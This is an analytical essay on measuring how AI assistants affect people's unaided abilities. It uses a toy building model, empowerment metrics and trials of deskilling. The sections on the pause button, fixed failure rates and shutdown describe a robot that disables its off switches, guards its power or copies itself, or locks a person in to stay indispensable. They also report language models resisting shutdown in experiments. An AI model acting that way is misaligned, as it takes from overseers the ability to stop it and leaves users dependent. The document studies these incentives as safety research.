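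If a locksmith can come after three days, the person's average empowerment after a permanent failure is about 1.94 bits instead of 0, which also lowers the measured penalty for lock-in. Lock-in then scores highest for any q up to about 0.65, and plain service never scores highest. The score therefore depends heavily on an estimate of how quickly she could recover.

### Whether she knows that help will come

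Averaging w and r assumes that she knows whether the assistant is working before she decides what to do. Communication engineers have studied the same issue in channels whose condition varies. *A General Formula for Compound Channel Capacity* (Loyka and Charalambous, 2016) distinguishes several models by what the sender knows and whether the possible conditions have probabilities. In the building, she is the sender, and the condition is whether the assistant works.

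Suppose instead that she has to commit to a plan without knowing, and that an unanswered request leaves her where she is. After plain service she has 16 plans. Three of them take her to her other rooms unaided. The remaining 13, which are twelve requests and staying put, all leave her in the same room if the assistant has failed. If the later state of the world shows whether the assistant was working, the best mix of plans gives her

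log₂( 3 + 13^(1 − q) ) bits

This is 4 bits at q = 0 and 2 bits at q = 1, as before, but it is lower than the weighted average everywhere in between. She loses something because a request that fails uses up her chance to walk to one of her own rooms. After lock-in she loses nothing by not knowing, since every plan leaves her in the same room if the assistant has failed. At q = 0.35 the scores are:

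| | She knows beforehand | She doesn't know | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Serve | 3.30 | 3.05 | 2 |
| Teach | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Lock in | 3.25 | 3.25 | 0 |
| Standardize | 3.25 | 3.25 | 0 |

If she doesn't know, lock-in scores highest up to q = 2/5 and teaching scores highest above that, while plain service never does. This is a poor argument for lock-in, which scores well only because it has already removed the alternatives she might have regretted not using.

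She can often find out whether the assistant is available by asking. *Equivalence for Networks with Adversarial State* (Kosut and Kliewer, 2014) shows that a channel in an unknown but fixed condition can carry more information if there is a path back to the sender, because the receiver can work out the condition and report it. Similarly, if she asks for the door to be opened and it stays shut, she can walk to one of her own rooms instead. If she has enough time for both, she is nearly as well off as if she had known from the start. The standard definition of empowerment doesn't account for this, because it scores sequences of actions that she fixes in advance. Asking helps less if the assistant drops out for moments at a time, because she can't infer from one answer whether it will answer her next request.

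The last column of the table uses the worst case instead of probabilities, as engineers do for a compound channel. In the building, the worst case is r, so the assistant again has no reason to open doors. Loyka and Charalambous note that this approach is too pessimistic when one condition is very bad but rare, and that assigning probabilities avoids the problem.

Not knowing whether the assistant is working could lower even her worst-case score. Suppose the doors responded only to her voice while the assistant was working and only to her keys while it wasn't. If she knew which condition applied, she could reach four rooms in either one, which is 2 bits. If she had to choose between speaking and using a key without knowing, she could guarantee only about 1.79 bits. This doesn't happen in the original building, because her own routes work whether or not the assistant does.

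### A score with more weight on bad outcomes

The closest published proposal is in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, which sets out Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham's goal-based metric. For each goal g that she might have, C_g is the probability that she attains it, with a discount for delay. The calculation uses a model of how she would behave if she had that goal, along with the robot's policy. Her power in bits is

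I = log₂ Σ over g of (C_g)^ζ

where ζ is greater than 1 and the paper favours ζ = 2. If she can attain any of k goals with certainty and without delay, her power is log₂ k, so treating each room as a goal gives the same figures as before. Unreliable help counts for less. A door that opens for her half the time adds only a quarter of a goal, because ½ squared is ¼. The behaviour model also deals with the keypad locks whose codes she doesn't know, since she would almost never get through them.

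The robot's long-term objective combines these figures across people, time and uncertain outcomes. For one person, and with the three parameters that control aversion to inequality and risk all set to 1, the robot maximizes the expected discounted sum of

−2^(−I)

When her options are certain, this is minus one divided by the number of goals she can attain. Going from one room to two raises it by 1/2, while going from 16 rooms to 32 raises it by only 1/32. The paper derives this shape from axioms, including one under which some losses of power for one person can't be made up by any gain for another. Applied to the building, it gives:

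| | Score with help | Score without help | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | −1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| Serve | −1/16 | −1/4 | −(1 + 3q)/16 |
| Teach | −1/8 | −1/8 | −1/8 |
| Lock in | −1/32 | −1 | −(1 + 31q)/32 |

Standardizing gets the same score as lock-in. Lock-in now scores highest only when q is below 1/25, serving scores highest between 1/25 and 1/3, and teaching scores highest above 1/3. The paper doesn't include this calculation. With γ = 0.99, lock-in stops scoring highest once δ exceeds about 0.04% a day, which means an average assistant lifetime of six and a half years. Under this score, an assistant that lasts 1,000 days on average should therefore serve her, whereas the plain average of bits favoured lock-in.

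The change also limits how much lock-in can gain from opening more rooms. Under the plain average, each doubling of the number of rooms adds one bit to assisted empowerment. At q = 1/2, lock-in would beat both serving and teaching if it opened more than 64 rooms. Under −2^(−I), the score with help can never rise above 0, so once q passes 1/13, no number of extra rooms would make lock-in better than plain service.

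A more cautious choice of parameters lowers the thresholds further. With −2^(−2I), for example, lock-in is the best option only below q = 1/321, and teaching becomes better than serving at q = 1/5. But no choice of this kind reduces the lock-in threshold to zero. The loss from being shut in one room is finite, so the gain from having more rooms always outweighs it when the chance of failure is small enough.

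### Planning for a robot that breaks down or turns hostile

To keep people from depending too much on the robot, an appendix to the same paper suggests adding a failure to the world model the robot plans with. At each step, the robot assumes a chance δ that it will become defunct and do nothing, either temporarily or permanently. The proposal requires δ to be greater than 1 − γ. For permanent failures, this makes q at least γ/(1 + γ), or about 0.497 with γ = 0.99. That is well above both thresholds for the −2^(−I) score, so the robot would teach. Under the plain average, serving would still score very slightly higher than teaching at δ = 1%.

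The condition has less effect when failures are temporary. With three-day repairs, q would be about 0.03 even at δ = 1%, which is just below 1/25, so lock-in would rank higher under either score. The appendix doesn't distinguish the two kinds of failure, and it describes the idea in a few sentences without a proof or an experiment.

It also describes a harsher assumption, in which the robot may become permanently corrupted and work to reduce human power. Under this assumption, the calculation reverses the sign of the power terms after corruption. This guards against her depending on the robot's goodwill as well as its reliability. For instance, letting the robot keep a master key is harmless if the robot breaks down, but not if it starts working to reduce her power.

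The harsher assumption doesn't always favour teaching. If the assistant could fit new locks on every door in an afternoon, she would have 0 bits once it turned hostile, whether or not it had taught her. The assistant could improve its score by giving up the lock-fitting tools beforehand. The sign reversal, the kind of minus sign Max Harms warned about, also needs careful programming, because a mistake in the variable that marks corruption could make a working robot follow the hostile plan.

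An experiment with an earlier version of the metric shows that the basic objective can lead a robot to help a person. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) describes a robot and a simulated human in a small grid world with a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing where the human wanted to go. The human needed nothing more from the robot once the door was open, so the experiment didn't test whether a robot would avoid making itself necessary.

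### Why helpfulness can count against a pause button

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* also analyses a robot that can enable or disable its own pause and destroy buttons. The person has y bits of power while the robot is active and x bits while it isn't. Being able to use a button also counts as power, so she gains one bit if only the pause button is enabled and two bits if both are. The robot assigns probability p to her pausing it at each step.

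If y and x are large, enabling the pause button gains about one bit and costs about γ · p · (y − x) bits, since she loses the robot's help whenever she pauses it. The robot therefore leaves the button enabled if

γ · p · (y − x) < 1

In the paper's simulation, y is 100, x is 90 and γ is 0.99. The robot enables the pause button if p is below about 9% and the chance that she would use the destroy button isn't negligible. If the gap between y and x were 20 bits instead of 10, the limit on p would be about 5%. So a robot that makes itself more necessary to her has more reason to disable the button.

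The limit is probably much lower under the paper's own definitions. Its proof scores y bits of power as −y^α, where α is a negative number, but the earlier definitions imply −2^(αy). With α = −1, the first version reproduces the figure of about 1/11. The second version gives the condition

γ · p · (2^(y − x) − 1) < 1

For a gap of 10 bits, the robot would then allow pausing only if p were below about 0.1%. The threshold falls as the gap grows in both versions, but much faster in the second.

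In this analysis the gap y − x is the dependence gap, w − r, which is 5 bits after lock-in, 2 after service and 0 after teaching. Under the second condition, an assistant that had locked her in would disable the pause button if it expected her to use it on more than about 3% of days. After service the threshold is about 34%, and after teaching the assistant would have no reason to disable the button.

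Destruction lowers the robot's score more than pausing does because it is permanent. Under the paper's approximate formula with p = 5%, the robot keeps the destroy button enabled only if the chance she would use it is below about 0.1% per step. Heitzig and Potham conclude in their 2025 paper that the robot would generally enable only the pause button, and that it might disable even that one if it judged itself very helpful. This is a problem for people who want to be able to switch off the systems they rely on most.

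### A fixed failure rate and one the assistant can lower

The weight q could be a fixed assumption or the assistant's own forecast of whether it will keep running. If q is a forecast, the assistant can influence it, for example by guarding its power cable, copying itself to another machine or hiding the switch.

Each of these raises the score by (w − r) times the reduction in q. Suppose the forecast is q = 0.4, so that serving scores 3.2 bits while teaching and lock-in each score 3. If the assistant can lower q to 0.1 by protecting itself, serving scores 3.8, teaching still scores 3 and lock-in scores 4.5. The highest-scoring plan is now for the assistant to protect itself and lock her in. Each step makes the other more attractive, because lock-in is less risky when the assistant is less likely to fail, and self-protection raises the score most when she can't do without the assistant.

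If q is fixed, the assistant gains nothing by protecting itself. According to *Agent Incentives* (2021), an agent can have an incentive to control something as a means to its objective only if there is a causal path from its decision, through that thing, to the objective. Using a forecast of the assistant's availability creates such a path, which a fixed q removes. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) describes how to train an agent that has no incentive to control a chosen "delicate" variable, even if the real environment provides one. The agent gets credit only for effects that don't pass through that variable, whose distribution is held at what it would otherwise have been.

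*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) applies the same idea to a stop button. The agent chooses its actions using a planning model in which pressing the button has no effect, although in reality the button stops the agent. The agent therefore has no direct reason to prevent a press.

Applied to an assistant, Holtman's model amounts to a failure rate of zero, and an assistant that plans as if it will never fail would choose lock-in. With a fixed positive rate, the assistant plans as if it will fail at the same rate whatever it does, so it prepares the person for its failure but still can't gain by trying to prevent it.

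Holtman also points out that indirect incentives remain. An agent that wants to make paperclips might threaten people into helping, and the threat would work better if the agent had first blocked access to the stop button. In the building, private locks on every door would also lock the cupboard that holds the switch. She could then reach the switch only by asking the assistant, even though its plans gave it no reason to protect the switch.

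Adding a fixed failure rate to a world model, as Heitzig and Potham suggest, has a similar gap. The pause button is still in the model, and the assistant can still prevent pauses by disabling it. Removing the incentive to disable it would require fixing the effect of pauses as well as the rate of breakdowns. A fixed rate also removes some good incentives, because the assistant gains nothing by charging its battery or installing a security update. Somebody would have to require such maintenance separately.

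### Whether systems do resist being switched off

An older argument predicts that most agents would resist being switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) shows that a robot that is certain of its objective has an incentive to disable its off switch unless the human is perfectly rational. It loses this incentive if it is suitably uncertain about its objective and treats the human's decision to switch it off as evidence about that objective. A robot that maximizes a fixed empowerment score has no such uncertainty, but in the two-button analysis it still keeps the pause button because the button gives the human another option.

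Elliott Thornley has proved a more general result about agents that can change the chance of someone pressing a shutdown button. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what would follow if nobody pressed the button will reliably prevent the press, and one with the opposite preference will cause it. Thorstad (2026) notes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that some ways of avoiding this conclusion reject the assumption that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button. One could penalize an assistant for the tampering itself, separately from any effect on the person's empowerment.

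Thorstad also reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut it down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers told the models to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply or by giving the reason for the shutdown.

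Thorstad considers this weak evidence of a general problem, because it comes from a single harmless task and one model accounts for most of the resistance that remained after the instruction. That seems fair, and newer models have replaced all three that were tested. The experiment also didn't involve anyone who would have lost something when the model stopped, so it doesn't test the incentive that dependence creates.

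A test of dependence would have to look at what happens before anyone asks for a shutdown. *ShutdownMod* (2026) tests seven models on software engineering tasks and measures whether they comply once a request arrives. The paper acknowledges that an agent could manipulate its operator into never making the request and still appear fully compliant. An assistant that had made itself indispensable would also appear compliant, which is the loophole Carey and Everitt describe.

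### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

In October 2026, users of Character.AI, a popular assistant, had to consider losing it. Its chatbots play characters, and many people use them as companions. The company filed for bankruptcy protection on October 12, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told users that the service was still running and that it hoped to find a buyer who would keep the service going, but would otherwise shut it down. Users could export their data in the meantime.

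Character.ai announced a buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, on December 2. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports a winning bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million and reports that the sale covers 21 million user accounts. The company expected to complete the sale around December 31, subject to a court hearing on December 7 and 8.

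A constant failure rate fits this history badly. Suppose a user on October 12 had estimated a 30% chance of a shutdown within the 51 days before the announcement. That is about 0.7% a day, which, with γ = 0.99, is enough to change the best choice from lock-in to service under the plain average of bits, and to teaching under the −2^(−I) score. An assistant relying on the forecast at the time would have started to prepare people only after the bankruptcy. Teaching takes time, and by then someone who had been locked in for a year might already have thrown away her old keys. A fixed and fairly high rate would lead the assistant to prepare her while everything still worked.

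The chance of losing the service also differed between users. Adults' accounts, characters and chat histories are to move to the new owner, but the accounts and data of people under 18 are not. The relevant q was therefore much closer to 1 for a younger user than for an adult, even though both used the same product. An export would give users a record of old conversations but not a character they could keep talking to, and it is unclear how well another chatbot could recreate the character from that record.

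The assistant had little control over any of this. The company blamed legal, regulatory and operational difficulties, and its fate depended on bidders and a court. But an assistant can affect its provider's finances, since customers who can't leave are more likely to keep paying. If the assistant's score used a real forecast of the provider's survival, making customers dependent would raise the score in two ways, by increasing w and by making the loss of the service less likely.

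## Trials that take the assistant away from people

In the building, unaided empowerment can be worked out from a list of doors and keys, but with real people researchers have to measure it. They usually let people work with an AI, take it away and then give them a test. The score estimates what people can do unaided on that task. If a second group did the same work without the AI, its score estimates how the first group would have done if they had never had it. The first group's score minus the second's then corresponds to r − n, and a negative result means the AI left people below the never-built threshold.

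### What a test score leaves out

A test score only partly measures empowerment. Testing people on fractions is like checking whether someone in a building with 32 rooms can get into the archive. A person with only the archive key does as well as a person with all 32 keys. A person who lost the archive key and gained ten others would score worse than before, although she could reach more rooms. Heitzig and Potham's metric adds up a person's chances of attaining each of many goals, and a trial supplies roughly one term of that sum.

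A test score depends on what a person knows, unlike channel capacity, which counted the keypad doors as open to someone who didn't know the codes. But the score also depends on effort, so someone who could solve a problem but skips it gets the same mark as someone who couldn't.

### Trials with a group that never had the AI

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey. All of them practised with their notes and textbook. Some also had GPT Base, a chat interface much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but used guidance from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The rest had no AI. Everyone then took an exam without any aids.

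| | Practice grades compared with no AI | Exam grades compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | no detectable deficit |

On the exam, neither group that had practiced with an AI tool beat the students who had only notes and a textbook, although the practice grades alone would have suggested that both tools had taught the students a great deal. GPT Tutor helped students a lot during practice and apparently did not reduce what they could do without it. GPT Base also helped during practice, but it left students less able to solve problems on their own than they would otherwise have been.

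*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a similar comparison with 52 programmers, half of whom had an assistant based on GPT-4o. All of them had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a Python library they had never used, and then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (p = 0.01) and was not significantly faster at the tasks. The gap was widest on debugging questions, probably because the programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

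None of these programmers knew Trio beforehand, so they had no skill in it to lose. Most presumably learned something about it during the tasks, so testing the same people before and after would probably have shown a gain in both groups. Measuring how much learning the AI had displaced required a control group. In the building example, the programmers who used AI correspond to the person who would have found keys to two more rooms if the assistant hadn't been opening doors.

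Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings to see how people used the assistant. The four who had it write all their code averaged 39% on the quiz. The seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65% and took only two or three minutes longer. The groups are tiny and people chose how to use the assistant, so the gap in scores may reflect existing differences between them rather than the effect of how they used it.

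"Never had the AI" also means only that the control group worked without the assistant for an hour. Shen and Tamkin recruited only people who had already tried AI coding tools, so their study can't show the effect of a career without them.

A larger set of trials produced more evidence of harm. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had the solutions, so people could get one just by typing "answer?". It then disappeared without warning, and they had to solve three more problems alone. A control group did all 15 problems alone. Of the other two experiments, one repeated the first with a better design and one used reading-comprehension questions.

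| | Solved after losing AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped after losing AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, original (305 people) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeat (585 people) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading (168 people) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the skip rates in the repeat.

The repeat gives the more reliable figure for fractions. In the original, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could reach three by copying its answers, so weaker participants were more likely to remain in the AI group than in the control group. The repeat used a pretest to screen everyone before the assistant appeared, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. It also gave the control group a sidebar that disappeared, in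 case the disappearance itself was distracting.

Part of the remaining effect may be due to people trying less hard. Nobody's pay depended on correct answers, and Liu and colleagues count skipping as a sign that people had stopped trying. People with a reason to care might have done better. The test also came straight after 10 to 15 minutes with the assistant, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

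In the repeat, 61% of the AI group said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers, and these people solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group, which had no assistant. Those who ignored the assistant solved 89%, well above the control group, although neither group used any help. So the people who used the assistant in different ways probably differed in ways that a pretest of three easy questions didn't detect, which weakens the evidence that hints are better than answers.

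### How far the results agree

Other randomized trials have had mixed results. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, describes one by Contractor and Reyes with 211 students. Those who had learned about an unfamiliar subject with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on an unaided test than those who had learned without it, and kept most of the gain a week later. In a trial by Barcaui with 120 students, those allowed unrestricted use of a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than the control group on a surprise test after 45 days. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no harm after the assistant was removed, and a modest gain for less educated participants. However, its follow-up questions were about the task participants had just completed with the AI's help, so they tested whether people had absorbed the answer more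 than whether they could work out the answer to a new task.

Walker, Fesler and colleagues reviewed the education research in Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (November 2026). Their repository held 1,686 papers at the end of June, but only 52 met their standard for strong causal evidence, up from 20 in their March review. Most of the new studies were of university students, although the review is meant for schools. They conclude that AI is more likely to help learning when students use it to understand material than when it produces work for them, though neither use helps consistently. A few studies found that gains lasted between three days and a week, but the reviewers could not determine whether they last longer. They call for more studies that measure learning after AI access ends.

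The results on hints conflict too. In a trial by Cao and colleagues, which the review includes, 199 American college students learned more from immediate answers with explanations than from a chatbot that offered encouragement and hints before the answer. Bastani and colleagues found roughly the opposite, so withholding answers doesn't reliably protect learning.

The evidence consistently indicates that people's performance with an assistant is a poor guide to their performance without one. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) measured the error in a logic puzzle task by predicting people's later unaided scores from their scores in a phase when AI was available. The prediction was too high by 0.22 units of the reward rate for people who had used the AI, and too low by 0.15 for those who hadn't.

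### The same doctors before and after

The best-known evidence from skilled work lacks a comparison group that never had the AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) followed 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and switched it on or off according to the date. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

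| | Colonoscopies | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

This study compares the doctors' results with their own earlier ones. The earlier results show what would have happened without the AI only if nothing else changed, and several things did. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of patients in about three months rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the data don't include how long each examination took. The later patients were also a little younger. Adjusting for age and sex didn't remove the fall, but rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest, which can happen by chance when an unusually good period ends.

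*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists these and other published objections, including that two related measures did not fall significantly. That objection is weak for the number of adenomas per colonoscopy, whose drop from 0.54 to 0.43 narrowly missed significance. It is stronger for advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, because doctors found them at almost exactly the same rate as before. An editorial on a separate colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls its results reassuring. The Polish figures are a good reason to run a randomized trial, but they don't establish that AI made the doctors worse.

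They also illustrate a problem with using the dependence gap to measure an assistant's value. Once the centres had the AI, doctors found adenomas 2.9 percentage points more often with it on than off, which looks like a benefit. But even with it on, doctors found adenomas less often than before it arrived, although that difference isn't significant after adjustment. If the AI did weaken their unaided work, part of its apparent benefit only made up for a loss it had caused. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this may have inflated the results of earlier randomized trials of AI in colonoscopy, in which doctors already used to the AI also performed the examinations without it.

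Rani and colleagues' study of fact-checking has a similar weakness. Over several weeks, people became less accurate on new items just after using AI, but *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that no group worked without AI over the same weeks, so the cause of the decline is uncertain.

### Fewer people will work without AI

A control group needs people who are willing to work without AI and who actually do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has found such people increasingly hard to recruit. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a METR trial, enlisted 16 developers, according to Fortune. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. They expected AI to speed them up, but tasks took 19% longer with it (95% confidence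 interval 2% to 39%).

METR began a second study in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, but both intervals include zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup. More developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, and another finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition.

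Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also put people off. But METR thinks the main cause is that developers expect more from AI, and predicts the problem will grow as models improve. The people and tasks missing from the study are those for which AI makes the most difference, so the study probably underestimates how much developers would lose by working without AI.

METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and fixed tasks that developers can't choose. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all of their tasks or none of them. That would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but would make them even less willing to join.

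None of these changes would show whether developers are losing skills. METR compares the same people with and without AI at about the same time, which measures the dependence gap. If AI saves more time next year than this year, the tools may have improved, the developers may have become slower without them, or both. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare unaided work on similar tasks over several years, ideally with a group that had kept working without AI.

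Some people who agree to work without AI use it anyway. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the no-AI group broke the rule, and in another about 25% did so despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin then switched to a recruitment platform where they could check screen recordings. An online trial without such checks may have AI users in both groups, which could hide a real difference.

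One way around the problem is to compare tasks instead of people. Walker and colleagues describe a study by Rismanchian and colleagues of an adaptive mathematics platform. Some problems on the platform are text that a student can paste into a chatbot, while others depend on graphs that are harder to enter. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time practising the text problems than the graph problems, and they did worse on the text problems in supervised tests. Nobody had to give up AI for this study, but it can't show which students used a chatbot, and the method works only while some problems remain awkward to solve with AI.

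People will also sometimes give up AI for a while. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) compared existing users who were asked to stop using AI with a control group. Two weeks after the break ended, those asked to stop were still less lonely and reported using AI less, although the usage records showed no significant drop. The same design could measure ability, and unlike a sudden removal, it would give people time to adapt before the test.

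### What people say about their own dependence

There are far more conversations with AI than trial participants. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving method to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for signs that a conversation might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe signs of the most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

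Some users talked as though they couldn't manage without the AI. One group asked for the exact wording of romantic messages, often over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, and came straight back for the next script. Others told the AI that it knew better than they did and asked its permission for basic decisions. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe signs of disempowerment, so an assistant trained on approval might learn to encourage such conversations.

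This evidence shows how people use an assistant, not what they could do without it. Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by outcomes rather than capacities, and say that losing a skill doesn't always count. By their definition, someone who navigates by GPS and has forgotten how to steer by the stars isn't disempowered, though her unaided empowerment has fallen. But someone who sends an AI-written letter that misstates her views is disempowered, even if she could easily have written her own.

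A user's own statement also can't establish whether she can manage without the assistant. After lock-in, the person in the building would be right to say that she can't leave the room without it. She might say the same, wrongly, after a year of good service, with her old keys still in a drawer. People also overestimate their abilities. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the students in Bastani's study who used AI were too optimistic about how much they had learned. A complaint of helplessness is a good reason to test someone, but only the test can show whether the complaint is true.

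### Which baselines these studies estimate

| Design | Examples | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Test after removal, with a control group that never had the AI | Bastani and colleagues; Shen and Tamkin; Liu and colleagues | Unaided performance against the never-built baseline |
| Same people before and after | Budzyń and colleagues | Unaided performance against the starting point |
| Same people with and without AI, task by task | METR | The dependence gap |
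| Conversation records | Sharma and colleagues | None of the baselines |

Removing the assistant is therefore the best measured of the four corrections, though mostly over minutes or days. In the trials with a control group, the AI group's scores estimate the removed-now baseline and the control group's scores estimate the never-built baseline. For a chatbot, these trials also cover a default policy of doing nothing, since a silent chatbot doesn't physically obstruct anyone. They don't cover other defaults, such as acting as the assistant's first version did.

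A score that allows for the chance q that the assistant becomes unavailable requires figures for performance both with and without it, which Bastani and colleagues provide. As a rough illustration, suppose the changes in practice and exam grades are comparable. GPT Base then scores 48(1 − q) − 17q. Having no AI scores zero, so GPT Base does worse than that only when q is above about 0.74. If q is lower, the correction would still favour GPT Base, even though it lowered exam grades.

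Tool-level empowerment has hardly been measured in people. None of these trials took people who were used to one assistant and tested them with another. METR's trial comes closest, since its developers presumably kept their editors and search engines when they worked without AI, but those tools are much weaker than the substitutes the developers could actually get.

A suitable trial would let people use their own assistant for several months, then move them to a standard open-weight model and compare them with people who had used that model throughout. Recruiting might also be easier than it was for METR's studies, because nobody would have to work without AI.

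## Legitimate help, trust and chosen reliance

A trial can show how much people lose when an assistant goes away, but not whether they were wrong to rely on it. A short-sighted driver can't read road signs without her glasses, but nobody thinks her optician has weakened her. A good correction has to distinguish her situation from lock-in, so it helps to test all four corrections on kinds of help that people already accept.

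### Five familiar cases

In this table, a loss means that the person scores lower under the correction than with the help working normally. The default policy is to do nothing.

| | Removed now | Default policy | Generic replacement | Small chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectacles | Large loss | No loss | No loss | Small loss |
| Insulin pump | Total loss within days | Total loss within days | Small loss | Small loss |
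| Surgeon, during an operation | Total loss | Total loss | Small loss | Small loss |
| Notebook used as memory | Large loss | No loss | Large loss | Small loss |
| Assistant, once she no longer carries keys | Total loss at first | Total loss at first | Small loss | Small loss |

Removing the spectacles correctly shows that the driver sees badly without them, but the optician isn't at fault, because the driver saw just as badly before. Her unaided score never falls below the never-built figure, and only a score that penalizes the whole dependence gap counts the spectacles as harmful. The default policy gives a better result because a lens that does nothing still bends light, and so does replacement, because any optician can make another pair from her prescription. The small loss in the last column is also fair, and a spare pair would remove most of it.

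An insulin pump supplies a hormone that people with type 1 diabetes can't make. The user would die without any insulin, but that was true before she had the pump, so a fair test takes away the pump and leaves her the injections she used to take. Removing the pump still reveals a weakness, because pumps usually deliver only fast-acting insulin. If hers stops, she can fall ill within hours, sooner than someone who takes a long-acting injection every day. That is a good reason to carry an insulin pen but doesn't justify refusing the pump. A sensible default would be a steady preset dose, since doing nothing is as dangerous here as in a moving car. The small loss in the last column understates the harm, because dying counts as no greater a loss in bits than being shut in one room.

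A patient under anaesthetic controls nothing, so even her assisted empowerment is 0 bits if the horizon ends before she wakes. Over a longer horizon, removing the surgeon halfway through the operation is catastrophic, but if the surgeon is removed a month later, she loses nothing and stays healthy. The result depends on the date of removal, which is unrelated to how well the surgeon treated her. Replacing the surgeon is a more informative test, provided that the "generic tool" is a competent colleague rather than instruments and instructions. If nobody else could finish the operation, the patient has a good reason to worry, but the surgeon has no obligation to correct her inability to operate on herself.

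The notebook example comes from Clark and Chalmers's *The Extended Mind*. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down whatever he learns and looks it up when he needs it. He wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, finds in his notebook that it is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Plain channel capacity would show no loss if the notebook disappeared, because he could still walk to 53rd Street. The table uses the stricter measure, which counts only what he would know how to do, and by that measure he loses a great deal. A new notebook would be blank, so the large loss under replacement is correct. Keeping a copy of his notes would prevent it. The default policy misses this danger, because a notebook that does nothing still holds his notes.

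Suppose the assistant in the building serves the person so reliably that after a year she stops carrying her keys. If it disappears, she is shut in one room, with 0 bits, until a colleague brings her keys that evening. She then has 2 bits again, as if the assistant had never been built. Over a short horizon, her score is the same as after lock-in. The measure should record the afternoon she spends shut in, but it should not treat the two cases as equal, because she can start carrying her keys again tomorrow without anyone's permission. If an ordinary door-opener that also works her own three doors replaces the assistant, she has 3 bits whether or not she carries keys, so her change of habit makes no difference under replacement.

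If the assistant's absence has weight q in the score, leaving her keys behind lowers her score from 4 − 2q to 4 − 4q bits. At q = 3% the difference is 0.06 bits, which seems about right for a small risk that she chose to take. With a larger weight, the score can favor a less reliable assistant. Suppose the assistant is unavailable one day in twenty, so she keeps carrying her keys. Her average with the assistant drops from 4 bits to 3.9, but she has 2 bits instead of 0 if it disappears. The unreliable assistant scores higher once q exceeds about 5%. If the score measures only unaided empowerment over a short horizon, the unreliable assistant always scores higher.

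### When the aid may be part of the person

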